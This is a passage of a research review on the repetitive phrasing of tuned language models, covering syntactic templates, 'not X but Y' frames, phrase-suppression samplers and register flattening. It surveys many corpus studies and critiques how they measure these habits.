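Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, went further and replaced every word with its part of speech, such as noun, adjective or determiner. They counted sequences of four to eight labels and kept the 100 most common in each corpus as its "syntactic templates". In the bridge sentence, "skill, patience and courage" becomes noun, comma, noun, conjunction, noun, which matches many other groups of three, including ordinary lists such as "butter, milk and flour". "It's not just a bridge" and "she is not yet a doctor" both become pronoun, verb, adverb, adverb, determiner, noun.

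The team had nine models summarise film reviews, news articles and medical evidence. Among the film summaries, 89% to nearly 100% of each model's texts contained at least one six-label template, compared with 46% of the human ones. Much of that gap comes from length, since the human summaries averaged 25 words and the models' averaged 93 to 204. Per word, OLMo 7B and GPT-4o used templates about as often as people did, while Llama 3 70B used them almost four times as often. In news, the models used templates roughly two to three times as often per word as people did. In medical summaries, which people write formulaically, seven of the nine models used templates less often per word than people did.

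OLMo's training data is public, so the team could search it for the source of the model's templates. They labelled 10 billion tokens of the pretraining text and listed the 50,000 most common six-label sequences. The list contained 75% of OLMo's templates, but only 34% of a random selection of other sequences. Some difference was expected, because templates are frequent by definition and sequences that are frequent in one English corpus tend to be frequent in another. The team also tested copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining. The first copy, saved after 4 billion tokens, was already better at predicting text that fits the templates than other text.

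Shaib and colleagues conclude that models learn templates in pretraining and that fine-tuning and RLHF do not overwrite them. This is good evidence that post-training didn't create the templates. It leaves open whether post-training made them more frequent, because the team did not compare a base model's output with its tuned version's.

Later studies have used similar measures. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* reports 0.016 templates per token in its own collection and 0.026 in TinyStories, an older collection where 59% of the stories contain "once upon a time". In *"It is important to consult" a linguist*, Stewart, Windsor and Casal (2025) compared how ChatGPT and human experts build clauses around verbs when they give medical and financial advice. The most common constructions were similar in both, and ChatGPT relied on them only slightly more. Most of what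 readers recognise as a chatbot's style seems to be undetectable at that level of abstraction.

### Counting "not X but Y"

When a researcher already has a frame in mind, the best tool is usually a regular expression, which is a search pattern with wildcards. One such pattern is "it's not", then up to eight words, then a comma or full stop, then "it's". It catches the bridge sentence, and would still catch it with up to five adjectives before "bridge". It misses "this is more than a bridge" unless the researcher thinks to add that wording.

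In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) searched research papers on language processing for a family of such contrasts. "Rather than" occurred 0.13 times per 1,000 words in papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in papers from 2026, many of which were probably written with a model's help. A bundle count would miss the phrase because it is only two words long.

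The team also gave models the titles and abstracts of real papers and had them write the rest. These are the rates in first drafts based on papers from 2019:

| Writer | "rather than" per 1,000 words | "X, not Y" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
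| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

All eight rows come from one register, but the results depend on which wording is counted. The Claude models use "rather than" about ten times as often as the human authors did in the same papers, but they use "X, not Y" at close to the human rate. GPT-6-sol overuses both. GPT-4o and Tülu 3, an open model, overuse neither, so not all tuned models overuse these wordings. The best performers on NC-Bench's *"Not X but Y" pattern overuse*, a leaderboard of bad writing habits with no named author, are also mostly older models. The human and GPT rows cover 200 papers, and the other rows cover 45 of those papers, for which the human rates were similar.

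Other members of the family are more common in other registers. "It's not X, it's Y", the form that people most often complain about, was too rare in the research papers for Zamaraeva and colleagues to interpret. They cite an industry study of web articles, *AI tells* (2026), in which GPT-6 Astra used corrective framing about 12 times as often as people did. That study's broad category includes "does not" as well as "not just".

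The habit also exists in Mandarin. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) counted *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y") in the answers of five commercial models to 1,061 prompts. The rates ranged from 2.4 per 10,000 characters for a GLM model to 8.7 for a DeepSeek model, compared with 0.9 in human writing. The human writers were answering different questions, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But the search counted versions without a comma only in the human text, so it probably understated the gap.

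### Finding overused phrases and suppressing them

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds and removes a model's overused wording. They generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model and divided the frequency of every word, word pair and word triple by its frequency in human text. They dropped function words first, which makes their triples a kind of skip-gram. For example, "heart hammered ribs" covers both "heart hammered against her ribs" and "heart hammered inside his ribs". This triple was 1,192 times as frequent in the output of Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, as in human writing. The exact figure means little, because it depends on a tiny count in the human texts, which included old books from Project Gutenberg.

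Dropping function words also deletes most of "it's not just a", so the team counted that frame separately. Some models used "it's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often as people did.

To suppress a pattern, their sampler watches the text as the model writes it. When a banned pattern appears, the sampler returns to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

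The strength s runs from 0 to 1. At 0.2, the probability falls a hundredfold, which is enough to steer the model away from "tapestry" in a story. In an essay about tapestry weaving, the model might give "tapestry" a probability of 99% and the next candidate 0.05%, so "tapestry" remains the most likely word even after the reduction.

The sampler checks whole patterns, so it can also ban frames whose words change. In a test on Qwen3 4B, it cut the "not X, but Y" family to zero. But it slowed writing by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

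The team therefore developed final token preference optimisation (FTPO), which trains the model to avoid the banned patterns. FTPO teaches the model to prefer several other tokens at the point where a banned phrase would begin, while keeping scores for the rest of the vocabulary close to their original values. In Gemma, it removed 83% to 92% of the banned patterns, and writing quality, as graded by a language model, stayed within about a point of the original on a 100-point scale. DPO on the same pairs removed 81% to 82% and lowered quality by 5 to 13 points.

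Those percentages cover only the patterns on the ban list. A model that replaced "a testament to" with "a tribute to" would count as fixed. Something like this happened when Zamaraeva and colleagues asked GPT-6-sol to revise its papers in response to a review. Its rate of "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77, so their combined rate increased. The model seldom swapped one for the other within a sentence, so anyone comparing the drafts line by line could have missed the change.

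### Judging whether the frame was needed

No search pattern can show whether an article needed its contrast. If a council wants to demolish the bridge as an ordinary road crossing, "it's not just a bridge" is a needed reply. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring pattern with only a weak connection to what the text needs at that point. The paper reviews work on eight developers' models and adds no new measurements. It found plenty of complaints about the newest models but few comparable figures. It proposes reporting, for each pattern, the share of answers that contain it and the share that contain at least one unneeded use.

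Peng and colleagues offer a way to estimate the second number. For each "not X, but Y", they check whether it rejects something true or misstates someone's view, whether X had come up in the context, and whether rejecting X adds anything new. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled 307 uses, and the team audited the labels. Only 1.3% of the uses were wrong, but 24% rejected an idea that had not come up, and 28% repeated a correction the answer had already made. Including two odd cases, 53% were correct but unneeded. Among 33 human uses, 33% were correct but unneeded, although with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

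The repeated corrections resemble closing lines that restate the point. Half of them came in the last 14% of the answer, and a third of them followed a phrase that signals a summary. The bridge sentence is probably one of them, since its article had already praised the builders.

People disagree about such judgements. Two annotators with a background in linguistics gave the same broad label to 77 of 100 uses in Peng and colleagues' sample. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) had readers mark the offending passages by hand and also found their judgements somewhat subjective. Two researchers on Zamaraeva's team labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" as annoying or legitimate without knowing which papers the uses came from. One marked 91 as annoying and the other 66, with only 19 in common.

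The two annotators agreed much more about the two periods than about individual sentences. The first was annoyed by 1.6% of the uses from 2019 and 11.5% of those from 2026, and the second by none from 2019 and 8.3% from 2026. Annotation can show that one corpus is worse than another even when readers disagree about individual sentences. However, both annotators expected the newer papers to annoy them more, which may have made them more sensitive to the phrase in general.

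### False positives and researcher choice

Patterns with open slots can match more text by accident than fixed phrases do. Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6-sol check 50 matches for each pattern in each period. It judged every match for "rather than" to be genuine. For "X, not Y", it judged 38% genuine in the 2019 papers and 94% in the 2026 papers, partly because the older text came from PDF files and was messier. A human check of 20 matches from each period gave 35% and 75%.

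In this case, false matches made the change look smaller than it was. The raw rate of "X, not Y" rose about fourfold between the two periods, but multiplying each rate by its share of genuine matches gives a tenfold rise. In another study, the same kind of error could instead create a false difference. Researchers therefore need to check a sample of matches by hand in every corpus, including the human one. Reading some text without the search pattern would also show how many real uses the pattern misses, which Zamaraeva and colleagues did not estimate.

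A harder problem is that researchers can vary the wording, the length of the gap and the treatment of commas, and anyone who tries hundreds of combinations will find some that separate models from people by chance. Zamaraeva and colleagues tested about 640 grammatical patterns to see which were associated with annoying uses of "rather than". After correction for the number of tests, ten passed on at least one set of labels, but none for both annotators.

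The best protection is to find the frames and correct the search patterns on one half of the prompts, then count those patterns unchanged in the other half. The same split guards against bundles that stand out by chance. Wu and colleagues also recommend separate samples, and Paech and colleagues measured their suppression on prompts kept out of training.

Splitting the data can't make up for a narrow choice of models or prompts, because both halves come from the same ones. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) reviews 44 studies, of which 25 used GPT-3.5, 40 included English and only nine used more than one prompt. A habit that GPT-3.5 shows in one half of its essays will almost certainly appear in the other half, even if no other model has it. The finished patterns should therefore also be tested on a model and a register that weren't used to choose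 them.

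## Do tuned models use more stock phrases than people do?

Tuned models use certain phrases far more often than people do, and in one large comparison machine text repeated word sequences more often overall. But the most direct comparison so far found fewer lexical bundles in ChatGPT's essays than in students'. The answer depends on the kind of text and on what researchers count, and with some of the published measures they have drawn the same conclusion from opposite results.

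### Bundles in student essays

*Does ChatGPT argue like students?* (Jiang and Hyland, 2024) compares the three-word bundles in 145 essays by ChatGPT and 145 by British students. *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy* (Hyland, 2026) describes the two corpora. The ChatGPT essays contain 72,819 words and the student essays 78,060, so the corpora are close enough in size to compare. The students wrote about four subjects: Britain's relationship with the EU, transport, boxing and the lottery. The researchers told ChatGPT to write essays of about 500 words on the same subjects as a "competent university-student writer".

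ChatGPT used fewer bundles than the students, and its bundles had a higher type/token ratio. It relied more on noun and prepositional bundles, such as "the role of". The students used more bundles that show how sure the writer is or that make the writer visible in the argument.

ChatGPT's higher ratio means that each of its bundles occurs fewer times on average, which by itself suggests that they are less formulaic than the students'. Suppose the students use 200 different bundles a total of 2,000 times, a ratio of 0.10, so that each bundle occurs ten times on average. If ChatGPT uses 150 different bundles a total of 1,000 times, its ratio is higher, at 0.15, but each bundle occurs fewer than seven times on average. Jiang and Hyland nevertheless take the higher ratio as a sign that ChatGPT's bundles are "more rigid and formulaic".

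ChatGPT's essays could still be more formulaic than the students', because the ratio doesn't measure how much of the total comes from a few bundles. In the same invented example, ChatGPT's five most common bundles might account for 400 of its 1,000 occurrences (40%), and the students' top five for 200 of their 2,000 (10%). ChatGPT would then have a much higher top-five share as well as a higher ratio. A top-five share or an entropy figure for the real essays would settle the question.

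The lower number of bundles in ChatGPT's essays may have more to do with a more formal register than with originality. Academic prose has fewer common bundles than conversation, and published academics rely more on noun fragments than British students do. ChatGPT's essays differ from the students' in the same two ways. Published essays on the same subjects would be a useful third corpus.

The design also limits what the result can show:

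- In corpora of this size, three occurrences amount to about 40 per million words. Bestgen's tests suggest that many three-word sequences reach that rate by chance.
- With four subjects and 145 essays, each subject has about 36 essays on average. A phrase about boxing or the lottery can therefore appear in many texts without being a habit of the writer.
- The prompt for transport asked for 16 essays at once. Hyland reports that ChatGPT wrote each essay independently, but if one reply contained several essays, the earlier ones could have influenced the wording of the later ones.
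- The researchers used one version of ChatGPT and no base model, so they can't tell whether tuning caused any of the differences.

ChatGPT also used more distinct words than the students, 7,164 against 6,975, in a slightly smaller corpus. In *More human than human?*, however, Zhang and Crosthwaite (2025) found that students used a more varied vocabulary than ChatGPT-3.5, whose vocabulary was more formal and technical. They compared 30 essays by ChatGPT-3.5 with 30 by students writing in a second language at an Australian university.

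Their study also covers collocations, but it provides little evidence about stock phrases. The researchers removed function words before listing the 20 most frequent collocations in each corpus, so a phrase like "the role of" could never appear. Each essay also had its own subject, so a single essay about solar power might put "solar power" on the list.

### Repetition in larger corpora

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* calculates the type/token ratio for all word sequences, including those that occur only once. It compares two samples from a public dataset, one written by various language models and the other by people.

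| | Machine corpus | Human corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 8.0 million | 8.0 million |
| Type/token ratio, three-word sequences | 0.473 | 0.656 |
| Type/token ratio, four-word sequences | 0.688 | 0.887 |
| Four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one | 31% | 11% |
| "One of the most", per million words | 348 | 109 |

The repetition figures follow from the ratios. If 100 occurrences include 69 different sequences, the other 31 are repeats. By this measure, the machine corpus is nearly three times as repetitive as the human one.

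This study and Jiang and Hyland's both concluded that machines write formulaically, although this study found a lower ratio in machine text and theirs found a higher one. Both findings may be correct, because one ratio covers every sequence and the other covers only bundles, but only the lower ratio is evidence of more repetition.

The machine corpus also relies more heavily on its commonest sequences, at least according to a line fitted to frequency and rank on logarithmic scales. If the slope of the line is m, then

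frequency ∝ rank^m

For four-word sequences that occur more than once, the slope is −0.62 in the machine corpus and −0.50 in the human one. On these fitted lines, the most common sequence appears about 18 times as often as the hundredth most common in the machine corpus, but ten times as often in the human corpus. The fit probably depends mostly on the many rare sequences, so it is a poor guide to the top five or ten, which a top-k share would measure directly.

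The choice of prompts could explain some of the difference. The dataset's creator gave several models a number of prompts. If many of the machine texts answer the same prompts, they will share subjects and wording, while a random sample of human texts may cover many more subjects. Pooling several models could shrink the difference, because a phrase that one model overuses makes up a smaller share of the combined corpus.

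The study also compares two books, which removes the effect of pooling. It sets *The Inner Life of an AI*, a memoir that ChatGPT wrote in response to a human editor's prompts, against the opening of *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American historian's autobiography. In samples of just over 30,000 words, 24% of ChatGPT's four-word sequences repeat an earlier one, compared with 1% of Adams's. Adams's most common three-word sequence, "he could not", occurs 22 times. ChatGPT uses "as an AI" 110 times, although that phrase is to be expected given the book's subject. Few people write a long text with as little repetition as Adams, so he is a demanding standard for comparison.

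Repetition can also be deliberate, so a high ratio isn't necessarily a sign of habit. In Samuel Beckett's *Lessness*, a short experimental prose work, 58% of the four-word sequences repeat an earlier one, far more than in ChatGPT's memoir.

### "A testament to the" in AI Brown

The corpora by Milička and colleagues are better suited to studying individual phrases, because every model continued the same texts. The English corpus, AI Brown, uses 500 openings, and the Czech corpus, AI Koditex, uses 676. The models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and range from davinci-002, a successor to the original GPT-3, to GPT-4.5. Most wrote one set of continuations at temperature 0 and another at temperature 1. AI Brown has about 27 million words and AI Koditex 21.5 million, counting punctuation marks as words.

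"Testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in AI Brown and seven times per million in BE21, so the models use it about 32 times as often as people do. In AI Brown, 73% of these uses (163 per million words) are part of the phrase "a testament to the", which does not appear in BE21.

This suggests that the models' wording is also more fixed. BE21 has about a million words, so it contains "testament to" about seven times. If each use had a 73% chance of being "a testament to the", the probability of finding no instances of the longer phrase would be about one in 10,000. Dialect may explain some of this difference, because BE21 is a British corpus and British writers can leave out the article, as in "is testament to".

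Milička and colleagues report that the phrase is rare or absent in base models. AI Brown includes only two base models, davinci-002 and Llama 3.1 405B, which together wrote about 4% of the words. It includes their text only at temperature 1, but has text from nearly all the chat models at both 0 and 1. Temperature 0 can increase the frequency of a phrase that a model already uses often, so a fair comparison would leave out the continuations at that setting. The most informative comparison is between the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 405B, which share the same pretraining.

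The overall rate of 163 also gives more weight to models that write at length. Two Gemini 2.0 models produced about a fifth of the English words, while GPT-4 produced about 3%. Averaging the models' separate rates would weight each model equally.

### Czech four-word sequences

The Czech results seem more extreme, largely because of one model. The most common four-word sequence in the human corpus, Koditex, is *bez ohledu na to* ("regardless"), at 14.7 occurrences per million words. In AI Koditex, it is *a to je to* ("and that is the"), at 346 per million. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which occasionally fell into loops in Czech, produced 5,966 of the 7,393 occurrences. Without that model, the rate falls to about 78 per million, still more than five times the rate of the most common human sequence. DeepSeek and the other Gemini 2.0 model produced most of the remaining occurrences.

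*Ať už jde o* ("whether it is about") is better evidence of a shared habit. It occurs 71 times per million words in AI Koditex and is common in models from several companies:

- GPT-4 Turbo uses it 178 times per million words.
- DeepSeek-V3 uses it 144 times.
- Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each use it about 113 times.

The phrase isn't among the ten most common sequences in the human corpus, the tenth of which occurs 7.4 times per million words. The models as a group therefore use it more than nine times as often as people do. Even GPT-4.5, which Milička and colleagues rank among the least formulaic models, uses it about 60 times per million words.

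The human and model texts in these comparisons are less well matched than the design suggests. The human counts imply a corpus of about 11 million words, so they seem to cover all of Koditex, whereas the models continued 676 written texts. Two spellings of "I think that", one of them colloquial, are near the top of the human list, which suggests that the human corpus includes speech. A broader mix of registers lowers the rate of any phrase used mainly in one of them. Counting phrases only in the human-written second halves of the 676 texts would avoid this problem.

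Some of the most common machine sequences are parts of the same longer phrase. "What is your opinion" occurs 994 times in AI Koditex and "is your opinion on" 990 times, almost certainly because both come from the question "what is your opinion on". GPT-4 wrote many of these questions, perhaps because a chatbot often ends by inviting a reply. GPT-4o's most common sequence, "24 continuation from p.", looks like a newspaper page reference, so a researcher has to read the matches before calling any of them a stock phrase.

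### One stock phrase in place of another

A model can change which stock phrases a text contains without increasing their number. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares five-word sequences in scientific papers from two periods and in papers that a language model modified. In the modified papers, "paper is organized as follows" became less common and "paper is structured as follows" more common. "It has been shown that" gave way to "it has been observed that". The published papers changed in the same direction, with fewer uses of "we can see that the" and more of "provide valuable insights into". This is one reason to think language models helped write some of those papers.

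Each of these changes replaces one formula with another, so bundle density could stay the same while the log ratios of individual phrases changed a lot. The study includes only sequences that occur at least ten times in both periods, so it would exclude a phrase that was almost unknown in the first period and common in the second.

Paech and colleagues looked for the phrases that models overuse most in fiction, and many of the top phrases for Gemma 3 12B describe bodily reactions. After they removed function words, "voice trembling slightly" was 731 times as frequent as in human text, and "felt profound sense" was 550 times as frequent. These ratios identify the phrases a model overuses most, but they don't show how much of its writing is formulaic, because a phrase can have a very high ratio and still be uncommon in the model's writing.

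They also found that the phrases models overuse are similar within a model family but differ between families. Someone who uses one chatbot every day may therefore notice more repetition than a corpus of many models would suggest. "A testament to the" seems to be an exception, since it is common in the output of instruct models from different companies.

### Overlap with existing text

An earlier line of research asks how much of a text already exists elsewhere. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, introduced the Creativity Index, which compares a text with a reference corpus of 900 million web documents. For a given length L, they calculate

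uniqueness = words outside any matching sequence of L or more words ÷ all words

Suppose a 20-word text contains an eight-word run that also appears on the web, and nothing else matches. When L is five, the run counts, so the uniqueness is 60%. When L is nine, the run is too short to count, so the uniqueness is 100%. The index adds up the uniqueness scores over a range of lengths, so a long match lowers it more than a short one.

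Lu and colleagues had five models write passages of novels, poems and speeches, each starting from a human-written opening sentence. Human authors scored 52% higher than the models in novels, 31% in poetry and 115% in speeches. These were published authors and famous speakers, so the results compare models with accomplished writers, not with people in general. Prompting ChatGPT to be bold and original made no significant difference.

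The team also compared GPT, Llama 2 and OLMo base models with their aligned versions, again on passages of novels. After what they call RLHF, the index was 30.1% lower on average when only exact matches counted, and 8.9% lower when close paraphrases counted too. They suggest that the models learned a style that people prefer, which made the surface wording less varied. The larger fall in exact matches fits that explanation. But the aligned OLMo model had gone through SFT as well as preference tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

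Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, found the opposite for OLMo 7B. They measured originality as the share of a text's word sequences that do not occur in the model's own training data, including the data for SFT and preference tuning. The instruct model was more original than the base model in all three tasks. For five-word sequences, the scores were:

| Task | Base model | Instruct model |
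|---|---|---|
| Finishing a children's story | 37% | 42% |
| Writing a line of poetry | 41% | 71% |
| Solving a practical problem with everyday objects | 52% | 56% |

Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they searched different reference texts. The tasks may also matter, since a single line of poetry written on request is very different from several paragraphs of a novel. Padmakumar and colleagues had only one pair of models, because few developers publish training data that researchers can search.

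Incoherent text can also score well on originality. Padmakumar and colleagues found that raising the temperature made a base model's word sequences steadily more original, but beyond some point the quality fell. A base model that goes off topic may produce many new word sequences. Some of the fall in the Creativity Index after alignment could therefore come from the models making fewer mistakes.

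*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) measures similarity of meaning instead of exact wording. In the SmolLM2 family of small models, instruction tuning made the output more novel, meaning less similar to existing text. When the models wrote without a human text to continue, the tuned models' texts also varied less in novelty than the base models' texts. When the models did have a human text to continue, both base and tuned models wrote text about as novel as human writing, which supports the suspicion that continuations hide some of the effects of tuning.

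None of these scores measures how often a model repeats itself. A model could invent a ten-word sentence, use it in every answer, and still score well on the Creativity Index. It would score poorly if it borrowed a different common phrase from the web each time, even if it never used the same phrase twice. Measuring overlap with existing text therefore can't replace counting bundles, although it may help explain where a model's bundles came from.

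### The missing count at each stage

No published study appears to have counted lexical bundles in the base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of the same model. Jiang and Hyland's bundle study covers only the finished assistant, and AI Brown includes the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 but no intermediate version.

Two studies have measured related patterns across training stages, but neither counted lexical bundles. Peng and colleagues counted one rhetorical frame, "not X, but Y", in Mandarin text from two open model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Karouzos and colleagues scored the variety of word sequences at each stage of Olmo 3. The score generally stayed level or rose after post-training across their tasks, but it only compares answers to the same prompt. The developers of all three families have released the intermediate versions, so anyone could count bundles in them without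 training a new model.

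## Do tuned models still vary their language by register?

Tuned models vary their language by register, but usually less than people do, and they use a noun-heavy style in most registers. The evidence comes mainly from grammar, because no published study appears to have compared the bundles that tuned models use in different registers. Most of it relies on multidimensional analysis, a method Biber introduced in 1988.

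### Multidimensional analysis

A program counts 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in each text, such as past-tense verbs, contractions and passives. It then compares each rate with the average for a large reference corpus:

z = (rate in this text − average rate) ÷ standard deviation

Factor analysis, a statistical technique, finds features whose rates rise and fall together. For example, texts with many contractions also tend to have many uses of "I" and "you" and relatively few nouns. A group of features like this forms a dimension. Each feature has a loading between −1 and 1, which measures how closely it follows the dimension. On Biber's main dimension, contractions have a loading of 0.90 and nouns −0.80, according to the table that Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) reprint in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*

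A text's score on a dimension is usually the sum of its z-scores for features with strong positive loadings, minus the sum of its z-scores for features with strong negative loadings. For example, if contractions load positively and nouns load negatively, a text with contractions two standard deviations above average and nouns 1.5 below gets 3.5 added to its score.

Biber studied 23 registers and found six main dimensions:

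| One end | Other end | Typical features of the first end |
|---|---|---|
| Involved | Informational | Contractions, "I" and "you", verbs such as "think" |
| Narrative | Non-narrative | Past tense, "he" and "she" |
| Explicit reference | Reference that depends on the situation | Relative clauses, nouns such as "development" |
| Openly persuasive | Neutral | "Must", "will", infinitives |
| Abstract | Non-abstract | Passives, linking words such as "however" |
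| Elaborated on the spot | Integrated | "That" clauses, "this" and "these" |

### Shift and flattening

A model can shift every register in the same direction. Its conversation and its news would then both be too formal, but would differ from each other as much as people's do. A model can also flatten the differences, so that its conversation and its news are too much alike. In this invented example, higher scores mean more involved language:

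| Average score | Conversation | Fiction | Academic prose | Average difference from people | Range across registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 0 | −15 | – | 45 |
| Shifted model | 20 | −10 | −25 | −10 | 45 |
| Flattened model | 15 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 18 |

The average difference from people reveals the shift but completely misses the flattening, because the errors in different registers cancel out. To detect flattening, a researcher has to compare the registers with each other:

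contrast kept = gap between two registers in the model's text ÷ gap between them in human text

The shifted model keeps 100% of the contrast between conversation and academic prose, and the flattened model keeps 40%. A real model can be both shifted and flattened.

### A shift towards nouns

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared base and tuned models on 66 of Biber's features. They started with 12,000 English texts, according to *Human-AI Parallel Corpus*, a guide to the data, with 2,000 each from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. From each text they took two consecutive passages of about 500 words. They gave models the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second passage.

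The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 at two sizes. After the team removed refusals and very short answers, 8,290 texts had usable output from all six. GPT-4o differed from people most clearly in these features:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | "leaning on his agility" | 5.3 times |
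| "That" clauses as subjects | "that he left" in "that he left surprised her" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisations, or nouns made from verbs and adjectives | "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Coordinated phrases | "skill and patience" | 1.9 times |
| Passives that don't name who acted | "the bridge was built" | about half |

All four tuned models used the first four features heavily, whereas the base Llama models used them at rates closer to people's. The base and instruct versions of Llama share pretraining, so the difference comes from post-training or from the way people prompt the two kinds of model. Size mattered little, as the 8B and 70B versions used the features in similar ways.

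These rates pool all six types of text, so they show a shift but give little evidence about flattening. GPT-4o might use five times as many participial clauses as people in every register, or it might use them at nearly the human rate in fiction and far above it in speech, which would make the two registers more alike.

The vocabulary results are better evidence of flattening. GPT-4o used "tapestry" about 155 times as often as people did. The word appeared in 23% of its outputs, and "amidst" appeared in 27%. Fiction made up only a sixth of the original texts, so if the outputs had the same mix of registers, both words must have appeared outside fiction too.

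*About the Human-AI Parallel English Corpus* notes that the human fiction came from Project Gutenberg, so much of it is old. That could exaggerate how modern or unusual a model's style looks. Reinhart and colleagues therefore built a second set of 9,615 texts from a corpus of contemporary American English. They trained classifiers to tell one model's text from human text by its grammar. The classifiers were typically right 93% to 98% of the time, even when the training and test texts came from different corpora, so the differences don't depend on old novels.

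The classifiers did much worse on scientific abstracts that GPT-3.5 had written from the titles of arXiv papers. Those trained on tuned models' text still beat chance, but those trained on base Llama text were right only 50% of the time, the same as guessing. If tuned models wrote in one style whatever the register, a classifier that had learned this style should have recognised it in abstracts too. The drop is therefore evidence against a single style, but the test changed the register, the model and the task at once, so any of them could have caused it.

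### A benchmark of imitation

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave each model a score for how well it keeps to a text's style. They used the continuations in AI Brown and AI Koditex. On each dimension they calculated

normalised shift = average of (human second half − model's continuation) ÷ standard error of the difference between the two human halves

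The formula includes the two human halves because people also change style as they write. In the English corpus, the second human halves scored 1.5 points lower than the first on the involved dimension, so they were more informational. A model's overall score is the square root of the sum of its squared shifts on all the dimensions.

Most models shifted English text towards informational language, explicit reference and less abstract language. The article labels the ends of the reference dimension opposite to Biber's loadings, so the direction of the reference shift needs checking. But the reported shift towards explicit reference fits Reinhart and colleagues' results, because nominalisations and coordinated phrases both count towards explicit reference.

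Models moved little on the narrative dimension, which Milička and colleagues take as a sign that narrative style is easy to imitate. Part of the reason may be that changes in different features cancel out. Participial clauses and past-tense verbs both raise a text's narrative score, with loadings of 0.39 and 0.90, so a model that uses far too many participial clauses and slightly too few past-tense verbs could have a normal score.

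The base version of Llama 3.1 was closest to human style overall, with a shift about as large as the difference between the two halves of the human texts. The older base model davinci-002 also did well, especially on the reference dimension, where most models failed.

In Czech, Claude 3 Opus had the best score, near 40, which even the worst models in English barely exceeded. But the scores aren't directly comparable, because the standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, and the Czech analysis has 676 texts and eight dimensions instead of 500 texts and six. These differences alone would make a model's Czech score about a third higher than its English score if it imitated both languages equally well.

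The overall score measures shift, since it averages over all texts before combining the dimensions. Flattening could leave it unchanged, as in the invented example. Milička and colleagues also plot each text separately, and these plots show several patterns:

- When GPT-3.5 received the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023, the style of every kind of text changed by a similar, large amount. This is a shift without much flattening.
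- The chat version of GPT-3.5 differed from its text-completion version mainly in fiction, while news and academic writing stayed about the same. Fiction became "even more skewed", which suggests that the gap between registers widened. Both versions had gone through tuning, so this isn't a comparison with a base model.
- The instruct version of Llama 3.1 gave some very different texts almost the same scores, around −30 on the involved dimension. This is extreme flattening, although the researchers describe these cases as complete failures, so they may not reflect the model's normal style.

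### The contrast between two registers

Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, tested flattening more directly. They compared 50 student essays with the openings of 50 Wikipedia entries, and had ChatGPT-3.5 write essays and entries on the same topics. One pair of prompts asked for 1,000 words and, for essays, told the model to "pretend to be a college student". The other pair asked only for a college argumentative essay or a Wikipedia article.

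The team measured the rates of 27 common function words, such as "the" and "not", and found the two main dimensions on which these rates varied. The team's test statistics can be converted into the probability that a randomly chosen essay and entry have scores in the order usual for human texts. A probability of 50% means that the scores don't distinguish the two registers.

| | People | ChatGPT-3.5 |
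|---|---|---|
| Main dimension, 1,000-word prompts | 98% | 52% |
| Main dimension, simple prompts | 98% | 93% |
| Second dimension, 1,000-word prompts | 92% | 60% |
| Second dimension, simple prompts | 94% | 59% |

With the 1,000-word prompts, ChatGPT lost almost all of the contrast on the main dimension. With the simple prompts, it kept most of the ordering, but its essays scored about the same as people's Wikipedia entries and its own entries were even more extreme, which looks more like a shift than a loss of contrast. On the second dimension, it flattened the contrast with both pairs of prompts. How much a model flattens its language therefore depends on the prompt as well as the feature measured, and a study with a single prompt could easily give the wrong impression.

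Dentella and colleagues also ran a multidimensional analysis on the texts from the 1,000-word prompts. ChatGPT's essays were nearly as dense with information as its encyclopedia entries, while students' essays were much less dense. Another dimension separated all of ChatGPT's texts from all of the human ones, mostly because ChatGPT used more nominalisations and coordinated phrases. The study did not include a base model, so it cannot show whether tuning caused these differences.

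*Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* (2025), a broader study of 11 models and eight kinds of text, found the same tendency. According to its abstract, both people and models vary their style from one kind of text to another, but people vary it more.

### Distance from people within each register

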